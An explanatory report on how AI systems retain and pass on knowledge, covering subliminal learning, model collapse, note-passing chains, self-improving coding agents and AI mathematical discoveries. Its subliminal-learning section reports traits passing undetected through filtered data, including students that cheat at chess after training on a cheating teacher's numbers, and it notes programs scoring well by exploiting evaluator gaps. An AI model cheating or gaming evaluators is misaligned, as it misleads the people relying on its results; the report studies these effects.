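*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes subliminal learning to a particular training method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits the number of independent directions in which the weights can change. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an addition of rank 1 has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. In a test for a preference for wolves, one student model named a wolf 50.4 per cent of the time when the test included the opening instructions used in training, and 12.9 per cent of the time without them.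 The untrained model did so 8.9 per cent of the time.

Feng and colleagues dispute that LoRA is the cause. When they tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student that had trained all its weights. At high ranks, penalising large changes to the weights strengthened the effect, as did using more different sequences. Feng and colleagues suggest that any restriction on how freely the student can fit the numbers favours a simple explanation of them, such as the teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect in a small Pythia model without LoRA. The effect no longer looks like just an artefact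 of LoRA, though its strength clearly depends on how developers train the student.

Cloud and colleagues proposed that teacher and student need the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested this with pairs of models that differ in known ways. They counted how many students came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group, whose teacher had no such preference.

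| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among these, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 per cent | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, same data in a different order | 47 per cent | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16 per cent | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19 per cent | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18 per cent | 1.9 |
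| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 per cent | 2.5 |

The percentages depend on which training settings the researchers tried, but it is clear enough that a common origin makes a large difference, even though it is not necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this by proposing that a preference corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. In this account, part of that direction is specific to the model, so data from one model carries the preference less reliably to another.

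Skills can pass this way too, not only simple traits such as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a task that cannot have occurred in its earlier training. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to explain 92 per cent of the variation in the outputs. It then continued lists of words and answered ordinary requests, and the researchers removed everything that contained digits or words from the task. Soft labels can carry much more information than the words the teacher chose. A student trained on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position explained 38 per cent of the variation, compared with 27 per cent for the best simple linear formula. When the student trained only on the chosen words, it explained none of the variation, although it did learn to answer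 with four integers.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and then had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, about half of the teacher's improvement. These results show unintended leakage rather than how well deliberate distillation works, because a developer who wanted to pass on letter counting would train the student on letter counting. Undesirable traits also leak. Students trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

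Human learners also copy habits their teachers did not mean to pass on, but the learners can see those habits. In subliminal learning, filters and readers don't find the trait in the data, so nobody can select against it before the student model acquires it.

### Training a new model on text

A new model can also learn from text that people and earlier models have written. This is the only training channel that draws directly on human culture, and it is expensive because the developer has to train the model from scratch. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports that three generations of Meta's Llama models were trained on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens.

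As more training text comes from earlier models, one danger is model collapse, in which each generation trains on the output of the one before and the models gradually lose the original data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this danger widely known. *Context Collapse* (2026) separates an early stage, in which rare content disappears, from a late one, in which the outputs become narrow and repetitive.

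The early stage resembles the random loss of traits from a small population. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 50,000 passages a model writes, and the next model trains on 50,000 of those passages. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 37 per cent, in which case the next model cannot learn it or pass it on.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues object that this setup discards the old data in every round, while text on the internet accumulates. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on short children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of stories of the same size. When these replaced the previous training data, each new model predicted the original kind of story worse than the last. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, performance stayed the same or improved. Larger amounts of purely synthetic data only slowed the decline, so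 preventing it depends on keeping the original data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, which suggests that a fixed reference set prevents the decline even if humans didn't write it.

They also analysed a simple linear model mathematically. If each round replaces the data, error after n rounds is proportional to n. If the data remain synthetic but grow in quantity, it is roughly proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which keeps rising, though ever more slowly. If the original data stay in the mix and everything accumulates, the corresponding sum is 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds 1.65. In multiples of the first model's error, this gives approximately:

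| Training data | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic data | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A growing amount of synthetic data | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Original data and all synthetic data | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The dispute has continued, partly because researchers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that keeps growing. *Context Collapse* cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which a model can stop improving when as little as 0.1 per cent of its training data is synthetic. Both can be true, since a model can stop improving without getting worse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports the view that accumulation only delays collapse and that each round may need fresh real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which regularly adding new real data prevented it.

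Selection also helps. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) starts from a theorem about chains of learners who combine what they observe with prior expectations. Under certain conditions, such a chain ends up at those prior expectations, just as the spears in Montrey and Shultz's model drift back to a novice's guess. Guo and colleagues ran ten generations with two models of 7 billion weights. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. They scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

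Keeping the 70 per cent of passages that a larger model rated most useful for tasks such as answering questions preserved this structure, while keeping a random 70 per cent did not. This suggests that a chain of models can keep its structure if something outside the chain tests what the models write. However, the evidence comes from a single preprint with five runs per condition, and each generation adjusted an existing model instead of training a new one.

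### Notes, files and messages

Instances also pass on knowledge in notes, memory files, shared code and messages. The text itself arrives without error, so any loss occurs when an instance summarises or rewrites the content, or when a later instance fails to find it or apply it correctly.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied rewriting with six models that are now old. Each model instance received a text, followed an instruction and passed the result on, for 50 steps. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. The researchers used 20 initial texts and ran five chains for each combination of model, instruction and initial text, for a total of 1,800 chains. They measured each text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was).

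The texts moved towards what students of cultural evolution call attractors, forms on which chains converge from different starting points. To find them, Perez and colleagues fitted a line

final value = I + s × initial value

to the results. When s lies between −1 and 1, repeated chains converge on I/(1 − s), and the strength of the attraction is 1 − s. Suppose that I is 6 and s is 0.25 for difficulty, measured in years of schooling. A text at 20 then ends the chain at 11, a text at 4 ends at 7, and further chains would bring both to 8.

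Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every combination of model, task and property. Attraction was weakest when models were told to rephrase a text and strongest when they were told to continue it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. The four properties measured are poor indicators of whether facts survive, so the experiment doesn't provide a loss rate for knowledge. The models also couldn't go back to the original, as instances that share a file can. A team of agents can avoid much of this drift by keeping the source and linking to it.

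Some skills may be impossible to pass on in a written note. Dubiński and colleagues could not find written instructions that made the original model as good at counting letters, or at predicting the random network, as the student models that had learned these skills through their weights. Human crafts have a similar limitation, since reading about a technique is a poor substitute for practice.

Researchers in 2026 are trying to connect the separate memories of different agents. *MemCo* (2026) lists several such systems. One shares records of past attempts across a population of agents, and others build common knowledge for agents that run on different models, which averaging weights cannot do. The paper concludes that the value of shared experience depends on the receiving agent's environment and current decision. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested a memory that combines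 experience from the agents of different users. It helped most when an agent had no relevant experience of its own, but larger pools of experience did not necessarily improve performance. An agent still has to pick out what applies to its own user, which is harder when it has a perfect copy of everybody's notes.

In the following table, capacity means how much a channel can carry.

| Channel | Fidelity | Capacity | Cost | What is lost |
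|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Exact | Everything in the weights | Storing and sending one file | The context of each instance |
| Averaging gradients or weights | High for copies with a common origin; about four-fifths of the benefit in DiLoCo's main test | Updates to every weight, in each round | Training all copies and exchanging updates | Possibly rare facts that only one copy meets |
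| Distillation with soft labels | Partial; unintended traits pass best between related models | Up to tens of thousands of probabilities per token | Running the teacher and training the student | Rare knowledge, especially in small students |
| Distillation with hard labels | Partial, and usually lower | One token at a time | Generating text and training the student | Rare knowledge and the teacher's other probabilities |
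| Training a new model on text | Good for common patterns, poor for rare ones unless original data stay in the mix | Trillions of tokens | A full training run | Rare content, and anything nobody wrote down |
| Notes, files, code and messages | Exact as files; content drifts when instances rewrite it | Large in storage, but limited by the context when an instance reads | Writing, searching and reading again for each task | Skills that are hard to put into words, and notes that nobody finds |

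## Have AI systems already passed the fidelity threshold?

A file of weights can last indefinitely without an error, but most of what an instance works out disappears with its context. AI systems may therefore be far above the fidelity threshold for knowledge stored in their weights and below it for knowledge they work out in context. Writers on AI safety have disagreed since 2023 about how much this matters. Their dispute began over whether the sudden growth of human culture is a reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

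### Pope's estimate

Quintin Pope, who studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, argued in 2023 that it does not. He was replying to people who expect a "sharp left turn", a moment when AI systems suddenly become capable in many fields at once and existing safety methods stop working. They often cite human evolution, in which capabilities grew enormously while the brain's design barely changed.

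Pope attributes the human jump to our ability to pass on part of what we learn, which let learning accumulate across generations. Other animals learn all their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die, and the next generation inherits only their genes, slightly changed. To compare the speed of cultural and genetic change, Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates per generation, against a single update by genetic evolution. Even if culture keeps only 1 part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

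The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and much of what a brain learns, such as how to walk, adds nothing to culture. Pope's estimate also covers gains but not losses. If a culture gains 120,000 updates and loses half its stock each generation, it levels off at 240,000, or two generations' worth of gains. A culture can therefore be much faster than genes without being above the fidelity threshold.

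Pope thinks AI developers avoid evolution's waste. They spend most of their computing power on one large model and keep its weights, rather than training millions of small models and deleting them all to keep only a slightly better design. Some experimental methods do put one learning process inside another, but in an example Pope cites, the inner process used only 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. He puts the ratio for evolution in the billions.

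Pope concedes that developers train each new model from scratch, but says that reusing the computation spent on earlier models would not add much, because each leading model uses several times as much as the last. A short calculation supports this. If every model uses g times as much computation as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used 1/(g − 1) times as much as the newest, which is 50 per cent when g is 3 and 11 per cent when g is 10. Pope concludes that AI is not due for a jump like the human one, though he accepts that AI research by AI could still bring fast growth in another way.

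His calculation concerns computation spent on training. It leaves out whatever instances learn after training, when people use the model.

### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, considers Pope's account of evolution speculative at best. Kulveit argues that passing on what an animal has learned is so useful that many ways of doing it evolved. Parents teach, offspring imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. About 10 per cent of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing. Kulveit takes these mirror neurons as evidence that monkeys can learn a great deal by watching. If other species could already pass on what they learned, the lack of a way to do so cannot explain why only humans advanced so rapidly.

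Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of culture as a second evolutionary search. Ideas that spread from brain to brain can vary and compete much faster than genes, and they do not die with any one person. Through this search, humans found fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists. To show how finding ideas differs from being able to transmit them, Kulveit imagines a species in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits gains a large advantage. The species may be able to transmit far more than 128 bits, but nobody gains the advantage until somebody finds the string.

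Pope answered that the animal channels are saturated, so they give each generation a roughly constant head start, whereas human culture can transmit more and more. In the cultural models, this would put animal traditions in a steady state and human culture in a runaway regime. Kulveit replied that Pope had only described a threshold that humans alone have crossed, without explaining how they crossed it. He also doubts that the amount an animal can transmit was ever the limit.

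The models are consistent with both explanations, because a culture can cross the threshold either by losing less knowledge or by creating more. Symbolic language may have had both effects, since it lets people describe a technique accurately and combine it with other ideas. We can't tell which effect was decisive just from the fact that human culture began to grow rapidly.

Kulveit's objection about AI is easier to test. He suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, or getting it to derive something new, then opening a new chat to see whether it retains what it learned, as a human would. An instance that works something out and then ends is much like the animals in Pope's account, which suggests that current AI systems do waste some learning in this way. They may not waste much, because most conversations probably produce little that is new to anyone else.

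### Is the human case evidence at all?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that people routinely learn from past cases without requiring exactly the same mechanism. He argues that if civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would surely be less inclined to expect a sudden jump in AI, so our actual history must be some evidence for one. Mowshowitz also thinks that AI systems looking for new training data would closely resemble humans creating better material for teaching their children.

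Pope's answer uses probabilities. Suppose that some general feature of learning systems, G, causes sudden jumps wherever it is present. Seeing the human jump should multiply the odds in favour of G by

P(jump | G) / P(jump | not G)

Someone who thinks humans could hardly have taken off without G will get a very large ratio. Pope thinks the arrival of culture made a jump nearly certain with or without G, so his ratio is about 1 and the human case is not evidence for or against G. He considers the slow history that Mowshowitz imagines nearly impossible.

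The argument is valid, but it depends on knowing why humans took off, which Kulveit disputes. If a jump was certain with G and had an even chance without it, the human case would double the odds of G. Mowshowitz later accepted that if the outcome was so certain in advance, people should discuss the mechanisms behind it instead of citing the history. For AI systems, that means finding out whether a trained model persists, whether an instance's discoveries reach other instances, and whether they reach the next generation of models.

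### Does a trained model persist?

A trained model persists as long as anyone keeps a copy of its weights. In this respect Pope is right, and AI systems are well above any plausible fidelity threshold.

However, a model whose weights stay fixed learns nothing that lasts. AI systems can build up a culture of their own only if something preserves what they discover after training.

### Does what an instance discovers reach other instances?

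Kulveit's test with a new chat shows that, by default, what one agent learns does not carry over to another. Developers can change this by letting one agent observe another or by saving what agents write. Several experiments show that later agents can then improve on earlier ones.

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which is learning to collect rewards by trial and error. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. In one set of experiments, the weights stayed fixed and each agent could learn only by updating its internal memory over several trials. A new agent began with an empty memory but could watch the best agent of the previous generation. The chance of seeing the older agent at any moment fell from 100 per cent in the first trial to zero in the last, so the new agent had to complete the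 last trial alone.

The tasks were to guess a hidden sequence of digits, to visit goals on a grid in the right order, and to find a short route between cities whose positions the agent could not fully see. Cook and colleagues counted a chain of generations as successful only if it outperformed a single agent with as much experience as the whole chain. The chain met this standard on the digit and grid tasks. On the route task it beat an agent with one generation's experience, but the agent meant to match the whole chain's experience never learned the task properly.

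Copying too faithfully was harmful. Before the test, the agents had learned how to learn from a demonstrator that made deliberate mistakes. When this demonstrator was too accurate, the agents relied on it too heavily and explored too little, and later generations improved less. When it was too unreliable, they did not learn to use a predecessor at all. Accumulation needed a mixture of copying and individual learning, as in Montrey and Shultz's model. It also needed the researchers to pick the best agent of each generation as the next one's example.

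Agents can also inherit tools. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. The weights of its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from an archive. That agent studied records of its own failures, proposed an improvement and rewrote its code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code.

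After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in a test from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included more precise editing tools and making several attempts, then choosing the best.

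Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that improved agents were better at producing further improvements. Progress also suffered when the system kept only the latest working version, because one bad change held back every later version. With the full archive, the system could return to any earlier version and keep versions that looked like a step backwards. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a change lowered the score, yet later agents built on it and overtook all their predecessors.

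The archive thus eliminates one kind of loss, but people designed it and the agents cannot change how it works. A run on SWE-bench also took about two weeks. Researchers have since built on the approach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which measures how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works.

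Language models can also pass on things that their successors could not have made. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of agents invented languages, some of which could be taught to new agents that were unable to construct such a language alone. *GlossoGen* concludes that existing models already have the foundations for cumulative culture, but this leaves open how much survives a long series of handovers.

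### How much survives a chain of notes

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this in 56 small artificial worlds. Each world was a text game scored from 0 to 5, with hidden rules that consisted of five to eight facts. Agents usually failed when they knew none of the rules, but usually succeeded when they received a complete statement of them in at most 300 characters. A short note could therefore hold everything an agent needed to know, provided that its writer had worked out the rules.

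Liu compared one agent that played eight games in a row, remembering everything, with a chain of eight agents that each played once and passed a 300-character note to the next. The starting situation changed every time, so only the general rules were worth passing on. All six language models did worse in the chain, which lost between 19 and 48 per cent of what a model gained from remembering its earlier games. For four of the six, the chain of eight agents only reached the level that the single agent had reached after about four games.

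Other versions of the experiment show where the knowledge was lost. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the stronger models, in the ten worlds where its chain lost the most knowledge.

| What each new agent receives | What the writer of the note can read | Average score in games 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | Records of every game so far | 3.47 |
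| Records of every earlier game | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every earlier game | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent that read the full records did as well as the one that had played the games. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Agents left out observations that made no sense to them, so later agents could not combine those observations with their own. Asking for better notes hardly helped, but giving the writer the old records did. These ten worlds exaggerate the problem. Across all 56 worlds, the ordinary chain scored 3.77, the chain whose writers could read the records scored 4.16, and the single agent scored 4.41.

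Liu also checked which facts each note contained. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was correct in one note was correct in the next 89 per cent of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14 per cent of the time. One can treat these as a loss rate of 0.11 and a gain rate of 0.14 per handover. If every fact that is not correctly stated counts as missing, the share of correct facts should settle at

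0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11) = 56 per cent

Starting from the 30 per cent that Liu observed in the first note, this simple model predicts 48 per cent by the fifth. The actual figure was 50 per cent, and it then stopped rising, so the chain had approximately reached a steady state. Halving the loss rate or doubling the gain rate would raise the predicted steady state to 72 per cent, because the ratio of the two rates matters, as it did in Lewis and Laland's simulation.

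The losses were largest in the hardest worlds, where cumulative culture would be most useful. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing by working in a chain in worlds that the single agent solved within two games. It lost a full point in worlds that took the single agent more than four games or that it never solved. Stronger models can work out more in one game, but Liu found that this only moved their losses to harder worlds. A chain of short notes is worst at preserving partial progress towards discoveries that take more than one lifetime.

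Human chains may do better. In an earlier study that Liu used as a template, chains of eight people who left messages about unfamiliar video games learned nearly as fast as individuals who could play without limit. But those players had two lives and did not face a new starting situation each time, so the two studies are only loosely comparable. Liu's results come from one author's artificial worlds, and the code is not public. Liu does not claim that losses would be equally large in real work.

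### Does it reach the next generation of models?

A new model can learn a discovery from its training data, if the developer collects the discovery and training preserves it. The discovery can also remain in files and tools that the new model uses.

Cook and colleagues also tested inheritance between training runs. Each new network started from random weights and trained alongside its predecessor, which it could watch less and less as training went on. On the digit task, one round of inheritance was enough to beat a single network trained for the length of five generations. On the route task it took two rounds, and later generations added little. The single network had settled too early on what it learned first, and a fresh start avoided this. Training from scratch can therefore be useful in itself, provided the new learner has access to what the old one knew.

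In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), four small language models, with 1 to 4 billion weights each, learned from each other's work. The models solved problems independently, and a solution was kept only if all the other models judged it correct. The best solutions entered a shared memory, and each model then trained on them. Average scores on four tests of mathematics and science rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

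| Version of the system | Average score |
|---|---|
| Models before training | 41.5 |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without training on the solutions | 45.5 |
| Without checking by the other models | 37.8 |

Removing the training step reduced performance more than removing the shared memory, so in this system much of the lasting benefit came from changes to the weights. Without checking, the models ended up worse than they began, since a system that retains everything can also accumulate mistakes. However, Zhuang studied the same four models throughout and did not test whether a newly built model would inherit what they had learned. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check.

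A newer model could use the tools from the Darwin Gödel Machine without any training. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent 59.5 per cent. With o3-mini, a model from another company, the scores were 23 and 33 per cent. Code that one model has written can therefore help later and unrelated models, though how much it helps depends on the model using it.

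These results support Kulveit's view that AI systems could keep more of what they learn, and they show that no fundamental obstacle prevents this. They do not show how much faster AI would improve if developers kept everything worth keeping. A jump on the scale of Pope's 100,000 would require instances to discover and then forget vastly more than training already gives them.

### What a measured loss rate would require

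Nobody appears to have measured the loss rate of AI systems in everyday use. According to Liu, no study of handovers on real tasks has been able to check the notes against a complete list of what there was to know. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether an agent failed to pass something on or never understood it.

A measurement would first need a record of what instances had discovered, including things they never wrote down. Researchers would then test later instances, and compare them with instances that had no access to the earlier work, because rediscovery can look like retention. Suppose that 60 per cent of later instances know a technique, and that 20 per cent of those without access work it out for themselves. If the two are independent, the share that inherited the technique is

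(0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 50 per cent

This is still not a loss rate as the cultural models define it, because they count a trait as lost only when the whole population has lost it. In Liu's chains, only one agent at a time held the knowledge, so anything missing from its note was lost unless a later agent rediscovered it. If three agents had written separate notes about the same fact, each with an independent 11 per cent chance of omitting it, all three would have omitted it about once in 750 cases. A permanent archive could reduce the chance of loss further. But *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies agents that leave lasting artifacts for later generations, treats the survival of artifacts as necessary but not sufficient for cumulative culture.

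To place AI systems above or below the threshold, researchers would also have to count new discoveries over the same period and in the same units as losses. A developer could attempt this using logs of its own instances, but would have to decide whether a small improvement to an existing tool counts as a new trait.

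## How much do AI systems invent?

AI systems could in principle produce all three kinds of innovation in the cultural models. A program rewritten to run faster is a modification, a proof that joins techniques from two branches of mathematics is a combination, and a new concept or a question nobody had asked would be a novel invention. Combination had the largest effect of the three in Lewis and Laland's main runs, so a technology that only recombined what people already know could still speed up cultural growth.

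A result counts as an AI system's innovation only if it is correct, it is new, and it did not come from the people working with the system. Most disputes since 2023 concern one of these conditions.

### The view that language models transmit culture

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues doubt that language models innovate much. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compares the models to writing, print and libraries, which help people pass on what others have found out. The paper distinguishes imitation, which copies an idea whether or not it is true, from innovation, which requires testing the idea against the world. A model that learns only from text can imitate many ideas but has no contact with the things the text describes.

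An AI system may reach a correct answer by reasoning or by remembering, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Yiu and colleagues therefore used problems in which familiar associations lead to the wrong answer. In one, participants had to choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent to hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve. The correct choice was the plant pot. Across a series of such problems, children aged three to seven chose correctly 85 per cent of the time, and adults 96 per cent. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, were almost as good as people at saying which objects go together. They were much worse at finding a substitute tool, and tended to choose the lid over the plant pot.

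Another test used a virtual machine that lights up when certain blocks are placed on it. Sometimes one block is enough, and sometimes it takes a particular combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying things. Language models given the children's observations as text did poorly at identifying which blocks mattered.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extended the argument to society. They argue against viewing large models mainly as intelligent agents, and compare these models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have accumulated. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and co-author, wrote in 2025 that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". *AI as Social Technology* (2026) restates this position.

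In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that were already published, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, had marked them as open because he did not know of a solution.

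The experiments by Yiu and colleagues are now old, and they qualified their claim about what models cannot do with "(yet)" in their paper's subtitle. Their theoretical argument holds up better, but it applies to a model on its own. If a computer runs the model's suggestions and returns the results, the combined system has evidence from outside the model that can prove those suggestions wrong. Calling a model a cultural technology also doesn't settle how much it adds to innovation. Print only transmits ideas, but it gave inventors far more of them to combine.

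### Modification by automated search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, puts a language model in contact with a test. It searches for better computer programs by a process modelled on natural selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives any program a score.
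2. The system picks programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs the changed programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best correct programs join the database, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The program can itself be the result people want, such as a faster scheduling rule, or it can construct a mathematical object whose quality a computer can measure. For example, if the task is to pack circles into a square, the evaluator checks that no circles overlap and adds up their sizes.

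If AlphaEvolve kept only the highest-scoring programs, its database would soon fill with near copies of one design. It therefore also maintains variety, for example by evolving separate populations side by side or by keeping good programs of different lengths and complexities. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive served a similar purpose.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Strassen's 1969 algorithm takes. A survey of scientific agents, *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), also lists improvements in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and compiler-generated code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) cites new results on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem.

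Other groups have built open versions of the method, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another, which equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. With equal budgets, it also outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems. The method evidently works outside Google and with models that anyone can download.

The method needs both a well-informed source of proposals and a fast evaluator, because the number of improvements per day is the number of proposals tested per day multiplied by the share that are improvements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100,000 random changes improves a program, as does one in 1,000 of a language model's proposals. With 10,000 tests a day, random changes would produce an improvement about every ten days, and the model's proposals would produce about ten a day. A programmer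 who tested ten of the model's proposals a day would need more than three months to find one improvement.

People still do much of the work of deciding what to search for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied how experts use AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would lead the system to valid solutions. A program can score well by exploiting a gap in the evaluator and still be useless. Some of the credit for AlphaEvolve's discoveries therefore belongs to whoever wrote the evaluator.

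### Why knowing how things relate leads to more discoveries

Most models of cumulative culture treat innovation as random, like the changes in the calculation above. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) asked what happens when innovators have semantic knowledge, by which they mean knowing how things relate to each other, for example that sharp stones cut and that plant fibres bind.

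The simulation has a population of 100 individuals that start with six basic items. Individuals try to innovate by combining up to three items, and a few combinations produce a new item that can go into later combinations. Each individual makes ten attempts per generation. In some it tries its own combination, and in others it copies a recipe from the most successful member of the population, if it already has the ingredients.

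The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of items. Six items can be combined in 83 ways if repeats are allowed, ten in 285 and fifty in 23,425. Random search therefore gets less productive as culture accumulates.

Individuals with semantic knowledge have a small neural network that learns from every recipe they know. It represents each item as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to items that appear in similar recipes. If red paint and blue paint combine with some of the same items, their lists become similar. An individual who learns that red paint can be combined with a log is then more likely to try combining blue paint with a log. Offspring inherit the parent's network but none of the parent's items, so they know which combinations tend to work but have to make every item again.

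Semantic knowledge enlarged the population's repertoire about as much as copying did. Populations with both discovered roughly twice as many items as populations that could only copy. Copying gave each network more recipes to learn from, and a better network led to discoveries that others could copy.

Yaman and colleagues then gave the same task to 1,243 people, who worked alone or in groups of six. Half saw pictures of real objects, and the other half saw abstract symbols that followed the same rules. Groups that saw real objects discovered about 1.7 times as many different items as groups that saw symbols, a figure converted from the published regression. Without meaningful pictures, people working alone did no better than a program that chose at random, although they could still reason and remember what had worked.

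This weakens the contrast between imitation and innovation. The participants had learned what stones and branches are for largely from other people, and this knowledge made them more inventive. In the simplified equation for cultural growth, transmitting such knowledge better would increase *b*, the rate at which existing traits lead to new ones. A model trained on text seems to acquire this sort of knowledge too. Yaman and colleagues compared their simulated networks with Sentence-BERT, a language model, and found that the two gave largely similar measures of how alike items were (a correlation of 0.65).

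The similarity has to be of the right kind, though. A coffee lid is closely associated with coffee but useless for holding a hot cup. In the experiment, successful combinations joined items that were much less alike than average, such as a cutting stone and a stick for a handle. People who could see what the items were tended to try dissimilar ones. Unlike the networks in the simulation, which learned only from recipes that had worked, a language model learns from whatever people have written, including their mistakes.

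The task also had a fixed list of 178 items to discover, and common sense was a good guide to most of them. Yaman and colleagues warn that strong expectations can make people overlook solutions that seem unreasonable. Their results explain how a system with a lot of existing knowledge could innovate faster, but don't show whether AI systems do.

### Open problems in mathematics

Open mathematical problems are a better test, because a model cannot copy a solution that does not exist. AI companies announced several solutions in 2026. In May, OpenAI reported that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. In August, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. The computation used to find the ten solutions cost about $2,000,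 and people then turned them into papers with the model's help.

According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the problems for at least a decade. If the experts are right, these results combined existing ideas, and the announcement made them look more like inventions. They may still be valuable, since nobody else had combined the ideas in that way.

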